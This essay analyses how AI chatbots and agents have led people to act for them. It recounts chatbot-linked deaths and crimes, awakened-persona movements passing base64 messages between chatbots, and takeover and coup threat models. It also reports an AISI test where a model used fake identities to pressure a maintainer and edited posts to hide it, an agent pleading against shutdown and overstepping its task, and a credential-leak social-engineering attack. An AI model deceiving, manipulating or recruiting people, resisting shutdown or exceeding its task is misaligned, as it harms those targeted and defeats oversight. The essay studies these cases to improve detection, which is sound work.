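The father alleges that Gemini's tone changed once his son started talking with it by voice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026). It took on a persona the son hadn't asked for, claimed to be deflecting asteroids from the Earth, and called him its husband and king. The son had turned to Gemini for comfort during a divorce, the family's lawyer said in an interview for O'Brien's *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (2026). He had no documented history of mental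 health problems, according to The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit*, which draws partly on chat transcripts seen by the Wall Street Journal.

The complaint says Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was a conscious superintelligence and that he had to free it from "digital captivity". ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* adds that it allegedly told him federal agents were investigating him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. If this is true, Gemini gave him a reason to ignore any objections from his father, whom he also worked with.

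By late September, according to the suit, Gavalas was carrying out "missions" for the chatbot. On 29 September he went to a storage site near Miami International Airport, wearing tactical gear and armed with knives. Gemini had allegedly told him to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot and leave no witnesses, but no truck came. Over the next few days the chatbot allegedly gave him more assignments, then told him he could leave his body and join it. He voiced doubts several times, including about what his death would do to his family.

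Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. Telling him it was an AI is a weak defense, because he already believed it was a conscious AI trapped in a warehouse. The referrals are a stronger defense, but according to his father the missions continued anyway. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* records a further allegation that Gavalas's account triggered 38 flags for sensitive queries about self-harm or violence and that Google never intervened. The family's lawyer told O'Brien it was unclear whether any human reviewer saw the most alarming conversations.

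In May 2026 Google asked the judge to dismiss the suit. It argued that the complaint is about what Gemini wrote, although it is framed around Gemini's design, and that such claims have consistently failed under product liability law (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026).

If the father's account is accurate, Gavalas traveled armed and without pay to a place the chatbot had named, within two months of first using it. Most human recruiters could not get that much from a stranger so quickly. But the mission makes little sense as a plan. The chatbot supplied real addresses, but nothing suggests that the truck or the robot existed, and an agent that wanted a robot body would have had to find out where one was. The instructions look more like the plot of a thriller, and language models readily continue a story in the direction it is already going. The case is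 therefore poor evidence that Gemini had an aim of its own, although Gavalas was in as much danger as he would have been if it had.

### A plan older than the chatbot

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. Over the previous three weeks he had exchanged long messages with "Sarai", a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika. The order of events matters for judging what the chatbot could have caused, and the table sets it out using Hilliard's *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023).

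| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Chail visits Amritsar and is angered by the massacre of 1919 |
| Early 2021 | He forms a plan to kill the Queen |
| February–April 2021 | He applies to the armed forces and the defence ministry's police, partly to get close to the royal family |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika and creates Sarai |
| 5 December | He tells Sarai that he is an assassin |
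| 17 December | He tells Sarai that his purpose is to assassinate the Queen |
| 22 December | He asks whether he could act sooner, and Sarai reassures him; he books a train to Windsor |
| 25 December | Police arrest him |

Sarai can't have given Chail the idea, because he had been planning the attack for most of a year and already owned the weapon. Hilliard also found that Chail had the idea before he became mentally ill. Chail was psychotic by the day of the attack, but Hilliard thought the psychosis had begun in September at the earliest.

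When Chail told Sarai his purpose, it replied "that's very wise" and said it thought he could succeed, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported from court. The psychiatrists disagreed about much of the case but agreed that this encouragement was a risk. Christian Brown, who treated Chail, thought his loneliness and depression made him especially vulnerable to encouragement. Nigel Blackwood, the prosecution's expert, didn't believe Chail was psychotic, but thought the chatbot's support may have strengthened his intentions.

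Sarai also encouraged Chail to stop, writing on 11 December that his purpose was to live. Two months after his arrest, Chail told police that he had remembered this while hiding in the grounds and gave himself up because of it. Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. A chatbot that both approves of an assassination and helps to end it is probably agreeing with whatever the user seems to want, or responding to the mood of the latest message, rather than pursuing a plan.

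Like Gavalas, Chail continued the relationship after being told that his companion was an AI. On 18 December he asked whether Sarai loved him only because of its programming, and it answered that it was "a robot through and through". The next day it told him their love was real. He still believed that they would be together after his death, and that the app connected him to an angel he had seen since childhood.

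Nobody can say whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without Sarai. He chose the target and the weapon himself. The chatbot expressed approval, reassured him about the timing and, according to his journal, told him the Queen would be at a castle. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years, starting in a secure hospital, with a further five years on licence.

### An address in New York

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey whose thinking had declined after a stroke, had romantic chats on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona made by Meta. He apparently did not know that he was talking to software. The chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman and invited him to an apartment in New York, according to Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025).

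His family tried to talk him out of the trip. On 25 March 2025 (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1180*, 2025), he hurried through the dark with a suitcase to catch a train, fell, and injured his head and neck. He died three days later. According to MWN Lifestyle, Meta declined to comment on his death but said the persona did not claim to be Kendall Jenner, the celebrity who had promoted an earlier version.

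The deception resembles GPT-4's claim to have a vision impairment, in that Wongbandue couldn't check it from inside the chat. Its consequences were far worse, although the persona had no task for him and nobody was waiting at the apartment. He was therefore not a proxy, though a recruiter with an errand for him could have used the same invitation.

His case also shows that an invitation doesn't have to be very persuasive when the first step is easy. Someone who boards a train to visit a friend isn't knowingly taking a risk, so research on dangerous activism is of little use in judging how hard he was to persuade.

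### Users who speak for their chatbots

The three men acted alone. Adele Lopez describes a much larger group, whose members acted mostly online, in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). She read hundreds of users' accounts by hand, perhaps thousands, mainly on Reddit. The users said their chatbots had "awakened", nearly always while they were using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbots now had names and personas, wrote at length about spirals and consciousness, and often became the users' friends or romantic partners.

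Many of these users then started a project on the persona's behalf. Some posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked. Others saved "spores", files that describe a persona in enough detail to restore it later, sometimes in another company's model. Users also founded forums, published manifestos and campaigned for AI rights.

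Lopez says most of these users had not seemed inclined to start such projects before. They worked without pay and tried to recruit others, so they look more like members of a movement than anyone in the field trials did. But nearly all they did was post text. Lopez mentions one case aimed more at changes in real life, which she calls "very non-central".

Some users also carried messages between chatbots by copying and pasting. In one exchange the two chatbots switched to base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what they were passing on. If so, they were unwitting proxies, though any of them could have decoded the messages with a free tool. The messages she decoded included commitments to non-violence.

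Lopez calls personas *parasitic* when they harm their users, mostly by reinforcing false beliefs, while getting them to spread the persona further. One commenter on the essay thought "misguided altruism" was a better description, arguing that people who believe a conscious being is in trouble will naturally post strange texts on its behalf, just as Christians spread the Bible because they believe it. Lopez replied that a host can be happy and well-meaning and still have a parasite, and that the chatbots also inflate their users' sense of importance.

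The commenter's account is more useful for understanding recruitment because it describes a motive a recruiter could appeal to. Schiavo had a milder version of that motive when she hosted the reading in Dolores Park, partly to set an example of kindness toward AI agents. In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas asks what the parasite comparison predicts. One prediction might be that personas that urge users to spread them become more common than those that don't, even if no person or AI intends this.

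The accounts can look coordinated because the same symbols, vocabulary and kinds of project appear in them repeatedly. Lopez thinks that most users arrived at these independently, since some were upset to find "their" ideas in other people's posts. The similarities can be explained without a coordinator, because everyone was talking to the same model, and its tendency to answer certain questions in a certain way would show up in thousands of separate conversations. Users then copied one another's seeds, which made the accounts more alike.

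On the forums, users could also find dozens of people who said the same thing had happened to them. An agent writing to isolated strangers can't supply that confirmation from others. The users built these forums themselves, often after ordinary ones had removed their posts.

Lopez takes seriously the possibility that some personas were deliberately preparing for an AI takeover, but she thinks it more likely that the behavior emerged without a plan. She found the documents some personas wrote about replacing civilization very silly. Even so, she may be giving the personas too much credit, because a user who asks a chatbot about its hidden self and encourages each mystical answer with another question does much to shape its behavior.

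### Bringing back GPT-4o

People acting in a model's interest had their clearest success in August 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users described the loss as the death of a friend or lover, and protested so strongly that OpenAI restored the model within days.

Users organized this campaign among themselves. They didn't need a recruiter, since they had an ordinary consumer's reason to complain when a product they relied on suddenly disappeared. Lopez at first thought the model had been lucky, then became less sure. But most of the protesters had just lost access to GPT-4o, so it is unlikely to have organized them.

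The movement, which became known as *Keep4o*, may also have involved death threats. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a post written partly with AI, says that users sent them to OpenAI employees in the model's own words. The post mentions this only in passing, and an accusation this serious needs better evidence.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026 despite further protests, and by then it reported that only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. Still, the first campaign changed OpenAI's decision within a week, without any agent having to write recruiting messages. A future agent that wanted to avoid being shut down could start with a large group of people who already wanted to keep it. The campaign provides no evidence on whether an agent would try this.

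### How common are these crises?

Lawsuits and news reports mostly record the worst outcomes, so counting them can't show how often people act on a chatbot's word. The lawyer who represents the Gavalas family also represents the heirs of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her in 2025. O'Brien reports that the heirs allege ChatGPT intensified the son's paranoid delusions about her.

Developers can count cases more systematically. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning, and that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to roughly 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. OpenAI warned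 that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare.

These figures don't show how many people became ill because of ChatGPT. In 2019, Hannah Jongsma and colleagues combined studies from many countries and found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people each year. At that rate, a group of 800 million people would have more than 210,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of the people in those cases would talk to a chatbot while becoming ill, and some of the transcripts would look alarming.

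Clinicians see fewer people but know more about each of them. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, said in August 2025 that he had seen 12 people that year who were hospitalized after losing touch with reality in connection with AI. He said AI was usually only one factor, alongside others such as lost sleep, drugs and isolation. That is consistent with the case of Chail, who was depressed and alone and had seen imaginary figures for years. It fits Gavalas's case less well, if he really had no earlier problems.

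A chatbot could plausibly make a delusion worse by agreeing with it. Friends tend to get worried or bored when someone keeps bringing up the same strange idea, while a chatbot will discuss it at any hour and add new details. Researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use a chatbot, or who used different models, to find out how often this happens.

The timing of changes to the models is some evidence that users' own beliefs don't explain everything. Lopez found almost no awakened personas of this type before January 2025, then a sudden increase around the start of April, following an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. They declined after OpenAI removed the model in August. But she was reading public posts rather than counting a fixed sample, and users were also spreading seeds and attracting attention during the same months. OpenAI could test the idea much better, because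 it can compare private conversations from the weeks before and after each update.

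## What the evidence means for threat models of autonomous agents

Gavalas and Chail each acted on what a chatbot told them, but probably neither chatbot had a plan that needed them. Threat models of autonomous agents start with such a plan. A threat model states who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what each step requires. For an AI system without a body, some of those steps usually require people.

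### What takeover scenarios ask of people

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no more capable than humans could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. He thinks they could do this without bodies by recruiting human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies would make money from ideas the AIs gave them, rent servers and acquire property for the AIs to use. Everything would officially belong to humans, so the authorities might not notice anything wrong.

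This plan requires a few people who stay committed for a long time and keep a secret. McAdam's and della Porta's research suggests that people rarely do this unless their friends are already involved. But an AI that needed only a handful of allies could look for them among a huge number of users. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were willing, that would be 800 people. The users Lopez describes, who campaign for their chatbots' rights, already feel some loyalty to an AI, but they also post about it constantly, which makes them poorly suited to keeping a secret.

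In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI called Sable that relies on people for physical work until machines can replace them. A scenario like this requires little loyalty from those people, because they only have to do a job and needn't know what it is for. In 2024, the evaluation group METR described a "rogue replication" threat model, in which agents outside anyone's control earn money, buy computing power and copy themselves. Such agents would probably deal with people mainly as customers, suppliers or victims of fraud.

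In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about the opposite case, in which AI replaces people instead of recruiting them. Seizing a country used to require many soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. If AI systems can do their work, a small group could take power without them. On this view, the difficulty of finding accomplices protects everyone else, and the danger grows as a plan needs fewer people.

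Milgram's obedience experiments show that people don't always refuse instructions to harm someone, though far fewer obeyed when two fellow "teachers" refused to go on. People may be more likely to refuse to help with an agent's harmful plan when they can see others refuse, which they can't do if the agent hires each person separately.

### Where the harmful aim comes from

A harmful plan can start with a malicious user, with an agent that exceeds its instructions, or with an outsider who hijacks the agent. Mehta and Deshkumar build their threat model for RentAHuman on these three cases, though they saw no example of a hijacked agent there.

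When a malicious user supplies the intent, the agent's role is to save labor. Security experts have generally assumed that criminals must find accomplices slowly, through underground forums or personal contacts. Mehta and Deshkumar argue that a marketplace with a programmatic channel removes much of this effort. The user needs no criminal contacts, and the platform's escrow payments make it easier for strangers to trust each other. But their data support this argument better for posting jobs than for getting them done, because posters filled few of the places they advertised.

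An agent may exceed its instructions while pursuing a legal goal. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later discovers that it has hired people to set up a pyramid scheme. The user can't be relied on to stop the scheme, because they learn of it only afterward. Training the model to refuse harmful requests may not help either, because the user didn't make a harmful request.

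The mathematician Hannah Fry demonstrated the third danger with an agent called Cass, which she built with the software engineer Brendan Maginnis. They gave it email, social media accounts and a payment card, and about two weeks to use them. In a group chat, they introduced Cass to an engineer called George, who was really Fry using another phone number, and told it not to share anything sensitive with him. George told Cass that its memory was about to be wiped and could be restored only if it disclosed everything. Cass gave him its passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website, according to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026).

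Maginnis considers an agent unsafe if it has access to private data, access to the internet and exposure to instructions from people it shouldn't trust. An agent that recruits strangers will nearly always have the last two, because it has to read what they write. Mehta and Deshkumar note that a worker's profile or finished work could contain hidden instructions. So each person an agent recruits for its principal also gets a chance to redirect it.

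### When agents turn to people unasked

The clearest evidence that an agent may try to use people without being told to comes from a test of hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI gave several AI models a difficult challenge on a simulated computer network. One, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, went outside the simulation's intended limits and tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to.

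A maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, had to approve the code before it could be added. The model created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and UK AISI's *Incident Report* found no evidence of real-world harm.

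If the maintainer had agreed, they would have acted as an unwitting proxy by taking the one step the model couldn't take itself. Centola and Macy argue that people often need confirmation from several others before agreeing to a risky request, and the fake identities imitated that confirmation.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations in ten runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about one in five), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the tenth was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 tried to enlist people less often, because most of the 19 recorded actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

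The test conditions made such behavior more likely. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. AISI notes that these mistakes don't fully explain the behavior, since it also happened when the model had everything it needed. But deceiving people is a common part of hacking, so an agent told to collect photographs of public notices would have less reason to try it.

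Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as simulated, so it may also have believed that it was deceiving nobody. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident without internet access. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model then usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm somebody real, but it still attacked in every replay in which it was left to continue its task, even with 16 such edits. When the notes also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays.

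The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. If they are right, an agent's answers to questions about ethics are a poor predictor of how it will treat people who obstruct it.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or fewer. These figures don't measure recruitment, because a model could try to deliver the code without first trying to influence anybody. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it wrote that the responses it received were fabricated.

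Anthropic's newer models almost never attacked, which is encouraging, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested, so they might act differently when they don't suspect a test. When giving reasons for stopping, the newer Claude models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while Mythos 5 mostly mentioned practical obstacles. In one run, a CAPTCHA kept it from opening an account. GPT-4 had needed a TaskRabbit worker to solve the same kind of puzzle.

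In February 2026, outside of any test, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted, and the agent published an article attacking him personally. Krook quotes the maintainer's view that the agent was trying to "shame me into accepting" its code. If so, this was coercion, because the article penalized him for refusing. The case is weaker evidence than the AISI incident about what agents do unasked, because outsiders couldn't inspect everything the agent's owner had told it. The maintainer told the story publicly, which probably hurt the agent's cause more than silence would have.

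Cass involved people in milder ways. Fry's team asked it to report a pothole in the London borough of Greenwich. It sent a complaint to the right address, then wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name. An assistant who sent that letter without asking would have gone too far, even though many people would consider it a sensible next step.

Later the team told Cass to run an online mug shop and threatened to delete the agent if it hadn't sold anything by 9 a.m. Cass pitched the mugs to the Science Museum and wrote to a newspaper's technology editor, explaining that it was an AI and would be switched off if it sold nothing. It made no sales. The task led Cass to contact people, but it seems to have appealed to the editor's sympathy without being told to. Schiavo felt a similar pull when she read that the AI Village's agents had called her their "PRIMARY HOPE",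 and she did help them. Fry ran the experiment for a video and chose a dramatic threat, so it is weak evidence of how often agents make such appeals in ordinary work.

In each of these cases, the agent approached somebody who controlled something it needed, such as approval for code, influence over a local council or access to a newspaper's readers. Each approach took place online and sought a small favor. None involved assembling a group or keeping people working over time. These cases support the concern that an agent will sometimes treat a person as an obstacle or a tool, but they are much weaker evidence that it would try to build an organization. They also don't show how often agents behave this way, because nobody has counted the agents that met the same obstacles and gave up.

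### People desert, make mistakes and talk

Even if an agent tried to build an organization, people might be too unreliable for its plan to work. Suppose the plan has ten tasks, each assigned to a different person who has a 95% chance of doing it properly. If the plan needs all ten and people fail independently, its chance of success is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With 50 people, it is 0.95^50, or about 8%.

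A 95% chance that each person does their part is a generous estimate for volunteers. Of the Dutch residents who wanted to demonstrate in 1983, only 40% did. At that rate, ten people would all do their part about once in 10,000 attempts.

The objection is much weaker when a plan can survive a few failures. If ten people who are each 95% reliable photograph ten different notices, the agent has a 99% chance of getting at least eight pictures. The calculation also assumes that people fail for separate reasons, but a mistake by the agent could make them all fail at once. For example, the wrong address in the AI Village's cleanup instructions could have misled every volunteer.

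### Spare people

An agent could assign two people to each task and need only one of them to succeed. The chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so a plan with ten tasks would succeed about 98% of the time. But some of the people who fail may report the request to the police. Suppose that 1% of people do this and another 4% just don't do the job. The table compares a plan that can continue after such reports with one that a single report would end.

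| People per task | 10 tasks, reports do no damage | 10 tasks, one report ends the plan | 50 tasks, reports do no damage | 50 tasks, one report ends the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 98% | 80% | 88% | 34% |
| 3 | over 99% | 74% | 99% | 22% |

With two people per task, the chance that neither reports the plan is 0.99², and the chance that neither reports it but both fail to do the job is 0.04². Subtracting the second from the first gives a 97.85% chance that a task is done without being reported. The chance that all ten tasks are done this way is 0.9785¹⁰, or about 80%.

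If one person reporting the plan would end it, assigning a third person to each task makes success less likely. Another volunteer can replace someone who doesn't turn up, but can't undo a call to the police. Inviting more people can therefore make a legal plan almost as reliable as the recruiter wants, but it soon stops helping a criminal one.

The 1% is an assumption, and it may be too low for an obviously criminal task. One report won't always end a plan, because the police may not believe it or may find nothing illegal in the errand it describes.

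### Small errands and paid strangers

An agent can also make workers less likely to report it by dividing its plan into tasks that look harmless. The JURIST commentary on RentAHuman gives the example of someone who wants to know another person's daily routine. An agent could ask several workers to make one ordinary observation each, and none would realize they were helping to follow anyone. They would have little to report, and the police would have little reason to act on any report they made.

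However, people who don't know a plan's purpose can't correct its mistakes. Schiavo could spot the broken branch of the village agents' story because she knew an audience had to follow it. A worker who receives a wrong address and no explanation will probably go there. Dividing the work also creates more tasks, any of which can fail. Some steps, such as setting a fire, are also hard to disguise.

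More errands also leave more records. No worker sees the whole plan, but a platform may have every posting from the same account, with its times, places and payments. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that would have flagged 52 of RentAHuman's 303 postings, only one of them wrongly. That result probably overstates how well the rules work, because they wrote them after labeling the same postings. An errand that seems innocent to a worker could also get past a rule, unless somebody compares it with the other errands.

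Finally, an agent can pay people instead of relying on their loyalty. Payment worked better in the field trials, but payments can be traced to whoever made them, and people who work only for money may accept a reward for informing on their employer. Failing to pay is also risky because it leaves the recruiter with an angry worker who has kept the messages.

The agent also needs money to start. Cass had a card, but when its owners asked for 50 paperclips, it ran up more than $100 in AI usage costs and got stuck at a website's bot checks. A more capable agent might earn money from remote work. Without a cooperative principal, it would still need an account to receive the money, and a bank would usually check who owned the account.

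These difficulties affect some threat models more than others. The AI in Karnofsky's scenario can avoid much of the difficulty by relying on a few allies, provided that it chooses them well. Agents that only buy and sell services can deal with thousands of people, because they don't ask anyone to do anything suspicious. A plan that needs dozens of strangers to commit crimes together and keep quiet looks much less realistic. Davidson and colleagues' concern becomes more serious, because replacing people with AI systems removes the helpers who might desert or talk.

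### Who answers for the crime?

Whether people agree to help an agent, and whether they report it, depends partly on who would be punished. Under English law, a person can commit the physical part of a crime without being guilty of it. Krook recounts an old case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know it was poisoned and handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder and did not convict his wife.

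Lawyers call someone in the wife's position an innocent agent, a human whom another person uses to commit a crime. A proxy who knows nothing of an AI agent's plan could rely on the same rule. According to Krook, a helper is guilty only if they know the essential facts of the crime, though a person who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking may count as knowing. The London arsonists couldn't have used this defense because they knew they were committing arson, even if they didn't know who the customer was.

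The innocent agent rule passes responsibility to whoever arranged the act. If an AI agent arranged it, there may be nobody to convict, because software isn't a legal person and can't have a guilty mind in the legal sense. Krook thinks a human who had written Sarai's messages to Chail would probably have been guilty of encouraging his crime, because English courts have accepted that a few approving words can be enough. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap". The makers of a machine that learns can't foresee everything it will do, so it can seem unfair to blame them, but nobody else controls it either.

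Krook introduces the gap with three scenarios:

- A user gives an agent a legal goal, and the agent commits a crime to achieve it. Neither the user nor the developer intended the crime, and the people it hired may not have known about it.
- An anonymous user sets the agent to work. Investigators can't establish what the user wanted, and the hired workers may be the only people they can identify.
- A user starts a team of agents, which recruit people in separate branches. Nobody in one branch knows what the others are doing, much as in a terrorist organization with isolated cells.

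Krook then adds a user who openly wants a crime and a group of users who share control. For all five situations, he considers whether each of the user, the AI agent, the developer and the human worker would be liable. Of these 20 outcomes, he finds clear liability in one, possible liability in ten and no liability in nine.

This count overstates the gap. Five of the nine outcomes without liability concern the AI agent itself, which no court could usefully punish. Justice also doesn't require all four parties to be guilty. When a user orders a crime, the user is liable, and it hardly matters that the software isn't. The law covers anonymous users too, but police have to identify them. British police have the same problem with El Money, the unidentified handler in the Starmer arson case, who was presumably human.

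The first scenario remains a serious difficulty because there may have been no human who intended or expected the crime. But developers' claims that they couldn't foresee it will become less convincing as evidence accumulates. After AISI's incident, a company would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to deceive strangers to achieve an assigned goal. A court could then ask whether the company took reasonable precautions, even if it intended no harm.

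Krook considers punishing AI agents directly but rejects the idea, because a user could open a new chat and repeat the offense with another copy. He proposes new offenses for people who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards, and strict liability for developers whose agents endanger society as a whole. Strict liability requires no proof of intent or carelessness. Britain's Animals Act 1971 already makes the keeper of a dangerous animal strictly liable, and Krook suggests a similar rule for users of agents known to be dangerous. The comparison works less well for an agent that has never misbehaved, because its user would have had no warning.

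Krook would also extend strict liability to hired workers where the risks are common knowledge. This is harder to defend, because someone paid $10 to photograph a building usually can't find out what the picture is for. A duty to take reasonable care, which Krook also discusses, would be fairer. For example, if an agent asked a worker to accept a huge transfer of money, the worker would have to make some checks first.

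Strict liability for workers could even help a criminal recruiter, because a worker who discovered that an earlier errand was part of a crime could not report it without confessing. Italy did the opposite by offering leniency to militants who came forward.

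## Signs by which recruitment by an agent could be detected

A worker who reports a strange errand, the developer that runs the model, the job platform and the bank could each notice that an AI agent is recruiting people, because each holds part of the record. An oversight signal is a trace that would let one of them detect the recruiting, ideally before anyone recruited has acted.

Nearly every step in recruiting people leaves a trace, but legitimate hiring leaves the same traces. An agent hiring people to take ten photographs of public notices also searches for strangers, writes to them, sends them to an address and pays them small sums. A trace therefore helps detect harmful recruitment only if it is clearly more common there than in legitimate hiring, or if whoever sees it can easily find out more.

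| Step | Trace | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Find people | Searches of profiles by place and skill | Developer, job platform |
| Reach them | First messages to many strangers, or one posting repeated | Developer, job platform |
| Move them to act | Offers, appeals, claims about who is asking | Developer, person approached |
| Give instructions | A place and a time, or a request for secrecy | Developer, person approached |
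| Check the work | Requests for photographs, or a web address where software collects results | Job platform, person approached |
| Keep them | Repeat payments and larger tasks | Job platform, payment provider, family |
| Coordinate several | Several people sent to one place or asked about one person | Job platform, police |

### Requests outside the assigned task

The developer can compare what an agent does with what its principal asked for. Suppose the principal asked for ten photographs and the agent starts looking for a locksmith. The job would look ordinary to both the locksmith and the platform where it was posted. Only someone who can read the original request would know that the job is unrelated to it.

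The fake identities that Mythos 5 created during AISI's hacking test were a sign of this kind, because the task gave it no reason to contact outsiders. The seven jobs that "Cursor Agent" posted on RentAHuman may have been another. If the programmer really didn't know about the jobs, a message asking whether they were wanted would have revealed that.

An agent searches for workers, sends messages and makes payments through tool calls, which are commands that the surrounding software carries out and can record. A monitor can count how many new people an agent has contacted without judging what it wrote to them. Recording what the agent had just read also helps. Krook points out that an agent takes instructions from at least two parties, its developer and its user, and that outsiders can add more. With a full record, an investigator could tell whether the user was malicious or the agent had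 been hijacked.

Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that the software connecting an agent to a job market should require a human's explicit approval before the agent can post a job in a high-risk category. This would mainly help with agents that exceed their instructions, since a user who wants the harm would presumably approve the job. A developer also sees nothing when somebody runs a downloaded model on their own computers, so other observers still matter.

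### Bursts, templates and many places at low pay

A job platform can see postings from many customers at once. Ordinary bot filters are little use on RentAHuman because the site gives software authorized access, so moderators have to look at how accounts behave and what tasks they request.

Rapid posting is a weaker sign of an agent than it seems. Among postings from the programmatic channels, 42% of consecutive pairs came less than a minute apart, compared with 17% on the website. But the website had twice as many postings, so it still accounted for 34 of the 75 rapid pairs. Some of those 34 probably came from two people who happened to post at the same time.

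Accounts are more revealing. The 99 programmatic postings came from 28 account identifiers, and the busiest five posted 49 of them. Each of these five showed at least two signs of automation, such as posting in bursts or reusing templates. A moderator who read the postings of those five accounts would have covered half of this activity. But the site invites automation, and one of the five was checking a library's opening hours, so a moderator could use these signs to choose which accounts to review but not to decide what to remove.

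A posting with hundreds of places at very low pay suggests that somebody wants accounts or followers in bulk. This sign is less useful for detecting physical tasks, which usually need one person in one place. To detect those, a platform could look for separate postings about the same person or address, whichever accounts they came from. The JURIST commentary on RentAHuman warns that no human at the platform sees enough of a divided plan to recognize it, which is a good reason to have software compare the postings.

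### Following the money

Krook notes that an agent can hire through an ordinary labor platform only after a user has given it card details or a login. Payments can therefore usually be traced to a person. Of the 303 postings in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, 290 offered pay in dollars or euros and the other 13 in a digital currency.

A bank could watch for an account that suddenly starts making many small payments to people it has never paid before. Companies that pay for surveys or photographs routinely do this, so the pattern alone is weak evidence. RentAHuman holds payments in escrow, so a card company probably sees money going to the platform and not to each worker. The bank may be most helpful after somebody else has raised an alarm, when it can identify the account's owner.

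### What the person approached can notice

The people an agent contacts see things that no platform does, especially if the conversation moves to the phone. Four signs are worth knowing:

- The requests keep growing. El Money, the handler in the Starmer arson case, paid for posters and graffiti before asking for fires.
- The recruiter wants the job kept secret.
- The recruiter gives reasons to distrust family or friends, as Gemini allegedly did when it told Jonathan Gavalas that his father was a foreign agent.
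- The instructions name a place and a time, but the reason for going is one the person can't check.

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Employers give good workers bigger jobs, people keep surprise birthday parties secret, and couriers deliver to whatever address is on the label. Secrecy and isolation are probably stronger signs than growing requests, because an honest customer seldom needs a worker to hide an errand from relatives.

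A request to leave the platform is another warning sign. In Mehta and Deshkumar's sample, 18 postings directed workers to contact or payment outside the platform, and the researchers judged all 18 to be security concerns. A worker who stays on the platform also has a record to show if something goes wrong.

It is worth asking a recruiter "Are you an AI?", but the answer may be false. Luna, the AI store manager in San Francisco, generally told applicants who asked, while GPT-4 lied to the TaskRabbit worker. It is more useful to ask who the job is for and then contact that person or company independently. Describing the request to a friend also helps, because the friend hasn't spent weeks getting used to it.

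A developer can look for the same signs in its chatbot's conversations. Chatbots normally respond to users' requests, so it is unusual for one to send its user on an errand. A monitor could also record whether the user or the chatbot first mentioned a place or a plan. Chail's and Gavalas's conversations with chatbots were both dangerous, but only Gavalas's looks like recruitment. Gemini allegedly gave him his missions, whereas Chail told his chatbot about an assassination he had already planned.

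Noticing a sign doesn't guarantee that anybody will stop the person. Google allegedly never acted on the flags that Gavalas's account triggered. Thongbue Wongbandue's family knew about his trip to New York, and he went anyway.

### What reaches the police

Police are usually the last to get involved, after the act has happened and perhaps after they have found the person who carried it out. The best evidence may be the messages on that person's phone, but these can look the same whether a human or an AI agent wrote them.

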